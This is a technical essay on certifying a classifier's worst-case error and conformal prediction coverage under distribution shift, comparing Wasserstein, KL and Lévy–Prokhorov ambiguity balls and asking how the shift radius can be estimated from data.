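The 0–1 loss has no Lipschitz constant because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary, the surface where the model's answer changes. An arbitrarily small change to an input can therefore turn a right answer into a wrong one, so the worst-case error depends on how many cases lie near the boundary.

Suppose that, for the model with a 1% error rate, 10% of all cases are correctly classified but lie 0.1 feature units from the boundary, and the other correctly classified cases lie farther away. If a share m of all cases moves from this group across the boundary, the average distance moved over all cases is 0.1 · m. A radius of r = 0.004 therefore allows 4% of all cases to cross, which raises the error from 1% to 5%.

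The dual formula shows that no distribution in the ball does worse. For 0–1 loss with plain distance as the transport cost, φ_γ equals 1 for an error and max(0, 1 − γs) for a correct case at distance s from the boundary. At γ = 10, it is zero for every correct case, so the bound is 10 · 0.004 + 0.01 = 5%. Replacing the 1% error rate with its Clopper–Pearson upper bound of 1.18% raises the certificate to 5.18%, slightly above the limit.

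The Wasserstein certificate depends on how far the correctly classified cases lie from the decision boundary, as well as on the error count. A second model with 100 errors in 10,000 cases, whose correctly classified cases all lie at least 1 unit from the boundary, would have a worst-case error of at most 1.4% at the same radius. A divergence ball would give both models the same certificate.

The protection also depends on whether the radius limits the average move or the largest one. The table applies a limit of 0.004 to the first model in three ways.

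| What the limit of 0.004 applies to | Cases moved across the boundary | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance (order 1) | 4% | 5% |
| Root mean square distance (order 2) | 0.16% | 1.16% |
| Largest distance of any case (order ∞) | none | 1% |

Most research on adversarial examples, inputs an attacker has altered slightly to cause an error, uses the limit in the last row. Bai and colleagues point out that an attacker whose changes are limited only on average is strictly stronger, because he can leave some images alone and change others more. A certificate against small changes to every image therefore does not cover a Wasserstein ball of order 1 or 2 with the same radius.

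### Units and the ground metric

A Wasserstein radius has units, whereas an f-divergence keeps its value under any reversible change of units. Suppose the feature in the example above is the width of a pen stroke in centimetres. If we measure it in millimetres, the borderline cases lie 1 unit from the boundary instead of 0.1, so a radius of 0.004 moves only 0.4% of cases across, and the worst-case error is 1.4%. The radius must be 0.04 to describe the same ball as before.

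If there is only one feature, a change in its units can be offset by converting the radius r. With two features, such as stroke width and page brightness, rescaling only one changes the shape of the ball, and no new value of r can undo that. Someone has to decide how large a change in brightness counts as equal to a one-millimetre change in stroke width. That decision is part of the ground metric, the distance between individual cases, which is itself part of the assumption about deployment.

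The ground metric also determines whether labels can change. In their work on classifiers, Sinha and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues, and Bai and colleagues all set the cost of changing a label to infinity, so the shift can change an image but not its label. This also excludes any Q in which a label becomes more or less common, even if Q contains no new images.

### Certificates from random noise

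Randomised smoothing avoids the need for a Lipschitz constant. The operator adds random noise to each input before passing it to the model. The probability of a correct answer then changes gradually as the input moves, even across a boundary where the model's answer changes abruptly.

Kumar and colleagues turn this observation into a certificate for a Wasserstein ball with fixed labels. Take two inputs with the same label. Their probabilities of a correct answer differ by at most the total variation between their noisy versions, because "the answer is correct" is a single event. Let ψ be an increasing, concave function that bounds this total variation in terms of the distance between the inputs. Averaging over the cheapest transport plan gives a bound of E_π[ψ(d)]. Since ψ is concave, this is at most ψ(E_π[d]), and therefore

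|accuracy under P − accuracy under Q| ≤ ψ(r)

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each direction, ψ(r) = erf(r / (2√2 · σ)), where erf is the error function.

In the running example, adding noise improves the guarantee under shift but increases the error under P. With σ = 0.1, a case 0.1 units from the boundary crosses it with a probability of about 16%. Since 10% of cases lie at that distance, the error under P rises from 1% to about 2.6%, assuming that the noise leaves the other cases unaffected. A shift of r = 0.004 can add at most ψ(0.004), or 1.6 percentage points. The worst-case error is then about 4.2% before any allowance for sampling error, compared with 5% for the model without noise.

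Kumar and colleagues certified ResNet-110 networks on CIFAR-10 photographs against four kinds of shift:

- **Colour shifts** multiply the red, green and blue channels by separate factors and then rescale the image. Distance is the size of the vector of base-2 logarithms of the factors.
- **Hue shifts** rotate every hue in the image by the same angle.
- **Brightness and saturation shifts** change the mean level of each. With noise drawn uniformly from a range of width a, ψ(r) is r/a, up to 1.
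- **Adversarial shifts** change pixels by a limited average Euclidean distance, which the attacker may distribute unevenly over the images.

For two of these, they found noise that makes the certified accuracy independent of the radius. If the noise rotates the hue by a random angle drawn from the full circle, an image and its hue-shifted copy have the same distribution after the noise. Then ψ = 0, and the certified accuracy is the same for hue shifts of any size, at up to 87.9%. For colour shifts, keeping one random channel and blanking the others has the same effect and certifies up to 87.1%. Against adversarial shifts, the certified accuracy was well above an undefended network's accuracy under attack. They also applied the theorem to training images altered to make them useless for learning, and certified a minimum accuracy on the unaltered images.

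These are strong results for narrow sets of shifts. For the first three kinds, the distance between two images is infinite unless the named transformation turns one exactly into the other. A photograph from another camera usually differs in sharpness and noise as well as colour, so even the certificate that holds at every radius does not cover it. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that predefined distances may not suit changes in weather, user preferences or facial expressions. The certificates also use 100,000 samples at 99.9% confidence, but CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images, so the samples must reuse images. Adding new noise to a reused image gives less information about P than a new image would.

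### Small moves for most cases, large moves for a few

Many real shifts change most inputs slightly and a few completely. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) describes such shifts with two numbers, r and ρ. Every source case may move a distance of up to r, and then a share ρ of the cases may move anywhere. The Lévy–Prokhorov ball contains every distribution that these two steps can produce. With r = 0 it is a total variation ball of radius ρ, and with ρ = 0 it is a Wasserstein ball of order ∞ and radius r.

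In the running example, the worst-case error is the share of cases within r of an error, plus ρ. With r = 0.05 and ρ = 0.02, no borderline case reaches the boundary, so the worst-case error is 1% + 2% = 3%. With r = 0.1 and the same ρ, all of them reach it, so the worst-case error is 13%.

For conformal prediction, the two numbers change the threshold in separate ways. Suppose the score has Lipschitz constant k, so that moving a case by r changes its score by at most k · r. The largest β-quantile of the score in the ball is then at most

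the (β + ρ)-quantile under P, plus k · r

To keep 95% coverage with ρ = 0.02, the analyst takes the 97% quantile of the calibration scores and adds k · r. If ρ reaches 0.05, the threshold becomes infinite and the prediction set contains every answer. For a fixed threshold q, coverage anywhere in the ball is at least the share of source scores below q − k · r, minus ρ.

Aolaritei and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and ImageNet with a coverage target of 90%. They added random noise of magnitude up to 1 to every pixel and replaced up to 5% of the labels with neighbouring ones. Ordinary conformal prediction lost more coverage as the shift grew. Their method kept its coverage, as did the chi-squared method of Cauchois and colleagues. The two methods' prediction sets were similar in size on ImageNet, but the Lévy–Prokhorov sets were much smaller on MNIST. The comparison was not quite even,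 because Aolaritei and colleagues had to tune the chi-squared radius by trial for each shift.

They also chose their own settings partly by judgement. They set ρ = p, as the theory suggests, but an estimated Lipschitz constant gave a rather loose bound, and they used k = 2 because it worked. The theorem requires a true Lipschitz constant, so these results show that the method works on the tested shifts but do not prove that it covers the whole ball.

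Aolaritei and colleagues ran a harder test on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. They calibrated on images from known camera positions and tested on new positions, where lighting, background and the mix of animals differ. Ordinary conformal prediction fell short of 90% coverage. Many combinations of r and ρ restored it, with larger values of one making up for smaller values of the other. The smallest prediction sets from these combinations held about 7 of the 182 classes. But the researchers found the combinations by measuring coverage on labelled images from the new positions, which an operator would not have in advance. They leave automatic estimation of r and ρ to future work.

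*When Environments Shift* applies this kind of robustness to motion planning. A simulated vehicle predicts the paths of two moving obstacles, surrounds each predicted position with a conformal region, and plans a route that avoids these regions. The planner summarises current conditions by the obstacles' average sideways speed, and a generative model produces calibration scores suited to those conditions. The robust correction covers the remaining gap between generated and real scores. The framework allows Lévy–Prokhorov balls, but the experiments use only the case ρ = 0, in which the threshold rises by the radius.

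The simulations covered ten environments, five of which had supplied training data for the generative model. When the vehicle planned its whole route at the start, calibrating on a single fixed environment led to frequent safety violations, and using generated scores without a robust correction still led to some. Replanning at every step reduced collisions even where coverage was poor. With the correction, the planner reached the 90% coverage target and near-perfect safety in all ten environments. One of the two robust variants took its radius from test data, and the other took it from a bound on the order-2 distance. The correction is for order ∞, and an order-2 bound does not by itself limit the largest move, so the simulations support the second variant more firmly than the theory does.

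### Four hard cases

A model that diagnoses skin conditions from photographs can face every kind of shift that distinguishes these balls. The table shows which balls can contain each shift. For the Wasserstein ball, changing a label has infinite transport cost. For the Lévy–Prokhorov ball, ρ is the smallest share of probability mass that must be allowed to move arbitrarily for the ball to contain the shift.

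| Shift | KL or chi-squared ball | Wasserstein ball | Lévy–Prokhorov ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new camera alters every photograph slightly | no | yes, at a small r | yes, at a small r with ρ = 0 |
| A new disease makes up 1% of cases | no | no | yes, with ρ = 0.01 |
| A known disease rises from 2% to 4% of cases | yes, at a KL radius of 0.0079 | no | yes, with ρ = 0.02 |
| Doctors relabel 3% of photographs from benign to malignant | no, if the old labels were unambiguous | no | yes, with ρ = 0.03 |

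Wasserstein balls are best suited to the case of the new camera, but only if its photographs are close to the old ones under the ground metric. Even a slight change in brightness can produce a large Euclidean distance, because it alters every pixel and the distance adds up all these changes. Kumar and colleagues therefore measure colour shifts by the factors that produce them.

Reweighting works better when the mix of known patients changes. The Wasserstein ball excludes such a shift because it changes the share of a label. An analyst could admit it by giving label changes a finite transport cost, say 1 unit. Moving 2% of cases from healthy to diseased would then require a radius of at least 0.02. But with the margins in the running example, that radius is more than enough to move all the borderline cases across the decision boundary, so the worst-case error is at least 11%. A ball large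 enough to include a mild change in the mix of patients would also include far more harmful shifts.

The Lévy–Prokhorov ball can contain all four shifts because a share ρ of cases may change in any way, including in their labels. As with total variation, the certificate must count all of those cases as errors, so ρ can be at most 3.82% under the 5% limit. The certificate can therefore cover a new disease that appears in 1% of cases, but not one that appears in 4%.

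Relabelling doesn't change the photographs, so the distance between the old and new images is zero. A divergence ball can contain the relabelled distribution if the old labels already varied. If doctors used to call a certain kind of mole malignant in 20% of cases and now do so in 60%, the density ratio for these moles is 3 for the malignant label and 0.5 for the benign one, and the divergence is finite. If doctors had never called such a mole malignant, no reweighting of the source could produce the new label.

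## Does a radius sized for sampling error also cover deployment shift?

So far the radius has mostly represented a change between testing and deployment, with the ball centred on the source distribution P. Much of the literature instead centres the ball on the sample and uses the radius to cover the gap between the sample and P. Both uses compute the largest mean loss over all distributions in the ball, but they need different radii. The radius needed for sampling error shrinks as source data accumulate, whereas the radius for deployment shift must be large enough to include the deployment distribution Q, and more source data do not bring Q closer to P.

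### A ball around the sample

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, study decisions based on past data, such as how to divide money among assets. The decision with the lowest average cost on the sample often performs worse on new cases because it fits chance features of the sample. They instead choose the decision with the lowest worst-case mean cost over a Wasserstein ball around the sample. They call that worst-case cost a certificate if, with probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the sample, it is no lower than the decision's mean cost under P.

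The proof has two steps. A concentration inequality supplies a radius at which the ball contains P with probability at least 1 − β. Whenever the ball contains P, the worst case over the ball is at least the mean cost under P. For large enough n, the radius is

r_n = ( ln(c₁/β) / (c₂ · n) )^(1/max(d, 2))

where d is the dimension of the data and c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on d and on the tails of P. (The case d = 2 needs a slightly different formula.) The theorem assumes independent cases from P and exponentially rare extreme values.

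As n grows, r_n goes to zero and, under conditions on the loss, the certificate approaches the lowest achievable mean cost under P. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that this convergence can fail when the loss jumps. In their example, P puts all its probability on one point, where the loss is 0, and the loss is 1 everywhere else. A ball of any positive radius allows all the probability to move off that point, so the certificate stays at 1. An error rate can behave this way if correctly classified cases lie exactly on the decision boundary.

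### The cost of containing P

The exponent 1/max(d, 2) comes from Fournier and Guillin (2013), *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*. They prove that when d is above 2 and extreme values are rare enough, the expected Wasserstein distance between P and a sample of n cases is at most a constant times n^(−1/d).

Their argument that this rate cannot improve in general uses data spread evenly over a cube. If we divide the cube into about n small cubes with sides proportional to n^(−1/d), a sample of n points leaves many of them empty. P still has probability in the empty cubes, and much of it lies at a distance of order n^(−1/d) from the nearest sample point, so it must move at least that far. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017) proves the same exact rate for d-dimensional distributions on general compact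 spaces. Distributions that do not fill the space can converge faster. If P has only two possible values, the rate is n^(−1/2) in any dimension.

The table ignores constants.

| Rate | Value at n = 10,000 | Extra data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| n^(−1/2) | 0.01 | 4 times as much |
| n^(−1/d) with d = 10 | 0.40 | 1,024 times as much |
| n^(−1/d) with d = 100 | 0.91 | about 10³⁰ times as much |

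An image has thousands of dimensions, so a radius from this formula would barely shrink with any realistic amount of data. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn consider the formula too conservative for practical use because its constants are loose, it ignores the data at hand, and the certificate may hold even if P lies outside the ball. They recommend choosing the radius by bootstrapping or cross-validation. Cross-validation trains on one part of the sample and tests on the rest, so it tunes the radius to new cases from P. It provides no information about Q unless the sample spans several environments.

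### Valid bounds from balls that miss P

A certificate bounds only one average, while a ball that contains P must be large enough to account for the whole distribution. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) notes that containing P is sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary, and that the smallest valid radius often shrinks much faster with sample size than the radius needed to contain P.

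Lam (2016), in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, shows the difference in a simulation with KL divergence. A shop orders 30 units of a product, and demand can take k different values. From 30 observations of demand, Lam computed the lowest and highest mean loss over a ball around the sample and checked whether the true mean lay between them. The usual radius for containing P with 95% probability is

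χ²(k − 1) / (2n)

where χ²(k − 1) is the 95% quantile of the chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, one for each free probability. In 1,000 repetitions, the resulting intervals contained the true mean 99.6% of the time for k = 5 and practically always for larger k. They were much wider than necessary. With one degree of freedom, because the mean loss is a single number, coverage was between 94% and 96% for every k.

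The smaller ball contains P less than 95% of the time. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn object to KL balls around a sample because, for continuous data, they never contain P. Lam's result answers this objection for a mean under P, at least for large samples.

In *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016) also replace the requirement that a Wasserstein ball contain P. For linear regression, they look for the smallest radius at which the ball contains, with the chosen confidence, some distribution under which the true coefficients are optimal. That radius shrinks like n^(−1/2), but Wu, Li and Mao (2022) point out in *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the resulting bounds hold only in the limit of large samples.

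Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proves finite-sample guarantees at the n^(−1/2) rate for general losses. These guarantees contain extra error terms, which Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023) remove for smooth losses on bounded data in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*. Wu and colleagues prove bounds at the same rate for models that use the features only through a weighted sum, and their bounds cover many risk measures besides the mean loss.

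Some applications do need a ball that contains P, for instance controllers that solve many optimisation problems under the same uncertainty. In *Structured Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos (2023) make the radius shrink faster for data with independent components by building a separate ball for each component and combining them. With ten independent one-dimensional components, each radius shrinks like n^(−1/2) instead of n^(−1/10). One of their two constructions contains only distributions with independent components. It is a good choice for sampling error, but if the components become dependent in deployment, Q lies outside the set at every radius.

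All these methods tighten the bound under P by making the ambiguity set smaller. A smaller set also leaves less room for Q.

### How far apart the two radii are

In the running example, with 100 errors in 10,000 cases, the error rate is a single number and Lam's radius has one degree of freedom. For a one-sided 95% bound, the KL radius is about

1.645² / (2 · 10,000) = 0.000135

A ball of this size around the observed 1% allows error rates of up to about 1.17%, close to the Clopper–Pearson bound of 1.18%, so the radius adequately covers sampling error.

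Reaching a deployment error of 5% takes a much larger shift:

0.05 · ln(0.05/0.01) + 0.95 · ln(0.95/0.99) = 0.0413

The shift needed to raise the error rate to 5% has a KL divergence of 0.0413, about 300 times the sampling-error radius. With a million cases and the same observed error rate, the sampling-error radius falls to 0.00000135 and the ratio rises to about 30,000. I calculated these ratios from the running example; they are not findings from the literature. They are larger than the corresponding ratios of changes in error rate because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change. At the original sample size, the allowance for sampling error is 0.17 percentage points and the shift raises the error rate by 4 points, which is about 24 times as much.

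The gap is so wide because sampling almost never produces changes of this size. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (Balsubramani, 2026) describes KL divergence as the exponential rate in classical bounds on sampling deviations. By Chernoff's bound, the probability that 10,000 cases from a source with a 1% error rate contain at least 5% errors is at most exp(−10,000 · 0.0413), or about 10^(−179), so no sensible allowance for sampling error would include this event. But moving to a new office with more handwritten forms can raise the error rate to 5% on the first day.

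A KL ball of radius 0.000135 around P lets the handwritten share of forms rise from 2% to about 2.2%. The office where that share rises to 20% has a KL divergence of 0.298 from P, roughly 2,200 times the radius.

### Accounting for both

Wasserstein distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the two radii can simply be added:

W(sample, Q) ≤ W(sample, P) + W(P, Q) ≤ r_n + r

If the sample is within r_n of the distribution it came from with 95% confidence, and the shift from that distribution to the deployment distribution Q is at most r, then a ball of radius r_n + r around the sample contains Q with 95% confidence. More data shrink r_n but not r. In high dimensions, r_n can make up most of the sum. With d = 10 and 10,000 cases, a sampling allowance of 0.40 would be 100 times a shift radius of 0.004, and the bound would be far higher than either the sampling error or the shift warrants.

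Azizian and colleagues show that a single ball can cover both without this cost. Their distance is of order 2. Let R be the radius around the sample and R_n a sampling allowance of order n^(−1/2). With the chosen confidence, the worst-case loss over the ball then bounds the mean loss under every Q with

W₂(P, Q)² ≤ R · (R − R_n)

With R = 0.1 and R_n = 0.01, this covers shifts of up to 0.095. With R = R_n, it covers only Q = P, so a radius just large enough for sampling error leaves no allowance for shift. The theorem also sets an upper limit on R, because at a critical radius the bound equals the highest possible loss, whatever the data. Since the proof requires smooth losses, the result does not apply directly to error rates.

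KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so adding a sampling-error radius to a shift radius can give a ball that is too small. Moving the error rate from 1% to 2% takes a divergence of 0.0039, and moving it from 2% to 5% takes 0.0163, but moving it directly from 1% to 5% takes 0.0413, about twice the sum.

For divergences, the remedy is to bound the source error first and then apply the shift, as in the earlier f-divergence certificates. A KL radius of 0.03 around P turns the Clopper–Pearson bound of 1.18% into a robust certificate of 4.7%, still with 95% confidence. With a million cases, the source bound falls to 1.02% and the robust certificate to 4.3%. More data would hardly lower the certificate further, because nearly all of its remaining gap above the source error comes from the shift radius.

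The same steps work in the same order for Wasserstein balls if the model is finished and a separate test set is available. Neither step requires the sample to be close to P in Wasserstein distance, so the dimension of the data does not slow convergence.

### Robust training and its error after a shift

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, observe that most existing guarantees require the radius to shrink to zero as the sample grows. In their view, this means robust training guards against overfitting rather than against shifts of appreciable size. Earlier bounds of this type also get worse as the radius grows, so they give no reason to choose a larger one.

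Their own theorem concerns the error in the target environment, meaning the mean loss under Q of a decision that robust training chose from source data. They measure it as an excess over the lowest mean loss that any decision could achieve under Q. For a loss with Lipschitz constant L and a radius r, the bound has three parts:

- **Sensitivity to shift**, L times the distance from Q to the ball around P. This equals L · max(W(P, Q) − r, 0), so it disappears once the ball reaches Q.
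- **A penalty for robustness**, the amount by which the best source decision's mean loss can rise within the ball. It grows with r.
- **A remainder that does not depend on r.** It contains a sampling term of order n^(−1/2) and the difference between the lowest achievable losses under P and Q.

The lowest achievable loss under Q appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels, leaving a bound on the deployment loss itself. But the bound still contains W(P, Q), which the source data do not determine.

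Ordinary training, which minimises the average loss on the sample, has a corresponding bound with L · W(P, Q) in place of the first two parts. The penalty can be as large as L · r, in which case increasing the radius does not improve the robust bound. This happens in Li and colleagues' worked example, where the source contains only the value z = 1 and the loss of a decision x between 0 and 1 is |1 − xz|. For every radius below 1, robust and ordinary training both give x = 1. The robust bound is no better than the ordinary one at any of these radii, and is worse if the radius exceeds the actual shift. Robust training improves on the ordinary bound only if the best source decision loses less than L per unit of radius.

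Li and colleagues then simulate a shop that stocks two products with an average demand of 50 units each. Each unsold unit costs 1, and each unit of unmet demand costs 3 for the first product and 5 for the second. The shift changes average demand but not how much demand varies. They compare ordinary training, robust training and robust satisficing, a method that fixes an acceptable loss instead of a radius.

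If the shop knows the size of the shift but not its direction, it can use that size as the radius. Over 500 random directions, robust training generally lost less than robust satisficing. With robust training, the shop ordered more of the second product, which saved a lot when demand for that product rose and cost something when demand rose mainly for the first. The savings were larger than the extra costs, but robust training did not improve on ordinary training in every direction.

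If the shop knows the direction of the shift but not its size, it has to guess the radius. The true shift was 16 units, and the guesses ranged from a third of that to four times that. When demand rose mainly for the second product, both robust methods could beat ordinary training even with a guess that was much too small, and robust satisficing could do better than robust training. When demand rose mainly for the first product, robust training performed about as well as ordinary training at small guesses and increasingly worse than it at large ones.

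An oversized radius also hurt performance in a simulation of ten stores that could stock up in advance or pay 30 per unit for emergency orders. When advance stock cost only 5 per unit, robust training with too large a radius did substantially worse than ordinary training. It kept buying stock after emergency orders had almost disappeared. When advance stock cost 20 per unit, it bought more cautiously and the disadvantage shrank.

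In these simulations, the methods use information that an operator may not have. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and cite earlier work showing that reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is generally impossible. Whether an operator can estimate the size of a shift in advance is a separate question.

### Does a finite-sample guarantee certify deployment?

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn define out-of-sample performance as the mean cost on a new case from P, so a 95% finite-sample guarantee obtained with a Wasserstein ball around the sample does not by itself cover deployment on a different distribution. *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) likewise describes distributionally robust solutions as robust against sampling errors. A developer could mistake the guarantee for a deployment certificate because the model is called "distributionally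 robust" and the guarantee concerns "out-of-sample" performance.

The ball may not contain Q even when its radius is much larger than the shift. At d = 10, the radius is 0.40 and the shift is 0.004, but the sample may already be almost 0.40 away from P, in which case Q is not guaranteed to be inside the ball. With the smaller radii of order n^(−1/2), the ball may not contain even P. Any accidental protection also fades as the developer collects more data, because a hundred times as many cases reduce an n^(−1/2) radius to a tenth, while the deployment environment remains as far from the source as before.

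Another reply is that robust training can make the model itself less sensitive to shift. The simulations show this happening, but it isn't guaranteed. Li and colleagues mention that for the shop's stocking problem, a standard Wasserstein ball of order 1 with no restriction on the type of shift leads to the same decision as ordinary training, however large the radius. This is because each unit of radius raises the worst-case loss by the same amount for every stocking decision, so the ranking of the decisions never changes. Their simulations therefore restrict the ball to changes in average demand.

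## Can the size of a future shift be estimated from data?

A deployment-shift radius is meant to bound a change that may not have happened yet. Researchers have proposed several ways to compute one from existing data, but each relies on an assumption that links those data to the deployment distribution Q.

### Searching the source data for its hardest region

Cauchois and colleagues estimate ρ from the same calibration data they use to set the threshold of their prediction sets. They reason that future cases may resemble any part of the present data, including the parts where the model does worst. Sets that reach 95% coverage in every subpopulation also reach it in any new mixture of them.

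Nobody can check every subpopulation, so the search covers only regions of a simple shape. A direction is a weighted combination of the input features, and a slab contains all inputs for which that combination lies between two limits. Each slab must hold at least a share δ of the cases. The first algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw many directions at random.
2. For a candidate threshold, find the slab with the lowest coverage along each direction.
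3. Choose the smallest threshold at which this worst slab reaches 95% coverage for most directions, for example 95% of them.
4. Convert the threshold to ρ by finding the largest radius whose worst-case quantile does not exceed it.

The second algorithm uses a single direction. It runs a regression on half of the calibration data to find the direction in which the scores rise, then uses the other half to set the threshold so that the worst region along that direction reaches 95% coverage. This is faster, but it finds the worst direction only under strong conditions. The same direction has to be the worst for every threshold, as happens when the inputs are Gaussian and the noise in the outcome grows along one direction.

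Both algorithms fix the threshold before they compute ρ. If no two scores are equal, the threshold and the radius give identical prediction sets, so the choice of f-divergence changes the reported ρ but not the sets. Converting the threshold to a radius is still useful because it extends the guarantee to the whole ball, including conditional shifts.

The analyst must choose δ in advance. It works much like a radius, because the search covers some of the distributions that a density-ratio cap of Γ = 1/δ allows. In the running example, 2% of the source forms are handwritten, so a region containing a third of the forms can be at most 6% handwritten and has an error rate of at most 3%. To find a region that resembles the office with 20% handwritten forms, the analyst needs a δ of 10% or less. If the source contained no handwritten forms, no value of δ would reveal the problem.

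Cauchois and colleagues first tested the search on synthetic data with ten features, using 5,000 directions and δ = 1/3. They shifted the mean of one feature by two standard deviations. Ordinary conformal prediction lost coverage as the scoring function became less accurate, while the robust sets kept their coverage over a fairly wide range of inaccuracy.

A second experiment, on nine public regression data sets, is less informative about estimating a radius because Cauchois and colleagues based the radius on the test shifts. They set ρ to 0.01, roughly the median divergence of the artificial shifts they were about to apply. The robust prediction sets kept average coverage above 95% on five data sets where ordinary prediction sets did not do so consistently.

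The most realistic test used new test sets for two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which other researchers had built by carefully repeating the original collection procedures. Published classifiers made 50% to 100% more errors on the new sets than on the originals. Cauchois and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 network on 70% of the original images and calibrated on the other 30%, over 20 random splits. The label sets produced by ordinary conformal prediction contained the correct label for 88% of the 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images, instead of the intended 95%, and for 80% of the 10,000 new ImageNet images, instead of the intended 90%.

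They estimated ρ with random directions, with regression, and with a classifier that separates high scores from low ones. All three estimates gave higher coverage than the ordinary method without substantially larger prediction sets. Under the two-outcome formula with f(t) = ½(t − 1)², a drop in coverage from 95% to 88% implies that the scores shifted by at least 0.052. For ImageNet, the minimum is 0.056. A radius below these minimums could not have guaranteed the intended coverage.

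These results support the method for mild shifts, since the new images came from an attempt to reproduce the old conditions. They support the connecting assumption less strongly. Cauchois and colleagues remark that the new test sets probably did not arise from the kind of shift their search assumes, so the prediction sets may have been large enough for other reasons. They call their approach "well-motivated, but still heuristic" and list the right level of robustness among the open questions.

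### The largest shift that a test would miss

Another proposal comes from Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent's work on decision-makers who distrust their own model of the economy. They ask which rival models the available history could not have ruled out. Suppose a statistician receives n cases, all from P or all from Q, and uses the likelihood ratio to decide which. The detection error probability is the average of the probability of mistaking P for Q and the probability of mistaking Q for P. It is 50% when the distributions are identical and falls towards zero as they become easier to distinguish. The analyst picks a level, such as 10%, and takes the largest radius at which the worst distribution in the ball still has a detection error probability of at least that level.

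For two distributions that are close together, the detection error probability is approximately

Φ(−√(n · KL(Q‖P)/2))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Setting it to 10% gives a KL radius of about 3.28/n. The table applies the rule to a model with a 1% error rate under P, with an exact calculation in the first row.

| Cases available | Highest error rate within the radius |
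|---|---|
| 100 | about 5% |
| 10,000 | 1.27% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.03% |

If three evaluators with these sample sizes certified the same model for the same office, the one with the least data would allow for a fivefold rise in errors, and the one with the most data would allow for almost none. The radius shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as the sampling-error radius for KL divergence does. At 10,000 cases, it is about 2.4 times the sampling-error radius.

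The rule makes sense for Hansen and Sargent's question of whether a model correctly describes the process behind the history. A longer history rules out more rival models, so the set of plausible models should shrink. Stéphane Bonhomme and Martin Weidner, who use the same kind of calibration in econometrics, also let the neighbourhood shrink as the sample grows. As a radius for deployment shift, however, the rule would require Q to be so close to P that a statistician could barely tell them apart with a sample as large as the source sample. Yet 30 forms are enough to tell the office with 20% handwriting from the source with a detection error probability of about 3%.

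### Using the observed shift to predict the unobserved one

An operator often has deployment inputs before they are labelled. These reveal the covariate shift but not the conditional shift. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) ask whether the size of the covariate shift can predict the size of the conditional shift.

Jin and colleagues use two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments, the Pipeline project and Many Labs 1. Together these provide 680 studies at 65 sites on 25 hypotheses. For each hypothesis, they take every pair of sites and treat one as the source and the other as the target. Each method receives the full source data but only the participants' characteristics, such as age, gender and education, from the target. It then produces a 95% prediction interval for the result at the target site, usually an estimated treatment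 effect. Since the target site also ran the experiment, the researchers can check whether the interval contains the result.

To compare the two kinds of shift, Jin and colleagues put both on a standardised scale. Let m(X) be the average outcome that the source data predict for a person with characteristics X. For a treatment effect, "outcome" means a transformed response whose average equals the effect. The two measures are

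covariate shift = √( mean over characteristics of (E_Q[X_ℓ] − E_P[X_ℓ])² / Var_P(X_ℓ) )

conditional shift = |E_Q[outcome − m(X)]| / sd_P(outcome − m(X))

In both projects, the conditional shift was smaller than the covariate shift for most pairs of sites. Both tended to be larger between an American site and a foreign one than between two American sites. The pattern depends on the scaling, and other measures either did not show it or led to much wider intervals.

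If the pattern holds at a new site, the analyst can first adjust the source result for the covariate shift and then allow an error in either direction of at most

covariate shift · sd_P(outcome − m(X))

The table compares this interval with the alternatives.

| Assumption behind the interval | Coverage (target 95%) | Width |
|---|---|---|
| No shift between sites | too low | – |
| Covariate shift only | too low, sometimes lower than without any adjustment | – |
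| Conditional shift within a KL ball | reached the target | much wider than the intervals below |
| Conditional shift no larger than covariate shift | reached the target for most hypotheses | much narrower than with the KL ball |
| Ratio of the two shifts as in the same sites' other experiments | close to the target | close to that of intervals that use the true ratio |

The researchers gave the KL intervals an unrealistic advantage by calibrating the radius with data. The intervals were still too wide to be very useful, because they guard against the most harmful conditional shift of a given size, and the actual shifts were rarely of that kind.

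Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of random shift, which divides the population into many small groups and multiplies the probability of each group by an independent random weight. These shifts have no preferred direction, so they move observed and unobserved characteristics by similar standardised amounts. Treatment assignment stays fixed, which makes the standardised conditional shift smaller. The model alone does not justify a 95% interval. If the two shifts had the same typical size and there were many characteristics, the conditional shift would stay below the covariate shift only about 68% of the time. The coverage in the table is therefore an empirical finding about these two projects.

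The same calculation can be applied to the scanned forms. Suppose unlabelled forms from the new office show that the handwritten share has risen from 2% to 4%, and no other characteristic is recorded. The covariate shift is 0.02/0.14, or 0.14. Adjusting for the new mix gives an error rate of 2%. The remaining variation in errors has a standard deviation of 0.071, so the allowance for conditional shift is one percentage point. Before any allowance for sampling error, the error rate should then lie between about 1% and 3%, which meets the 5% requirement. If the handwritten share rises to 20% instead, the interval runs from about 1% to 19%.

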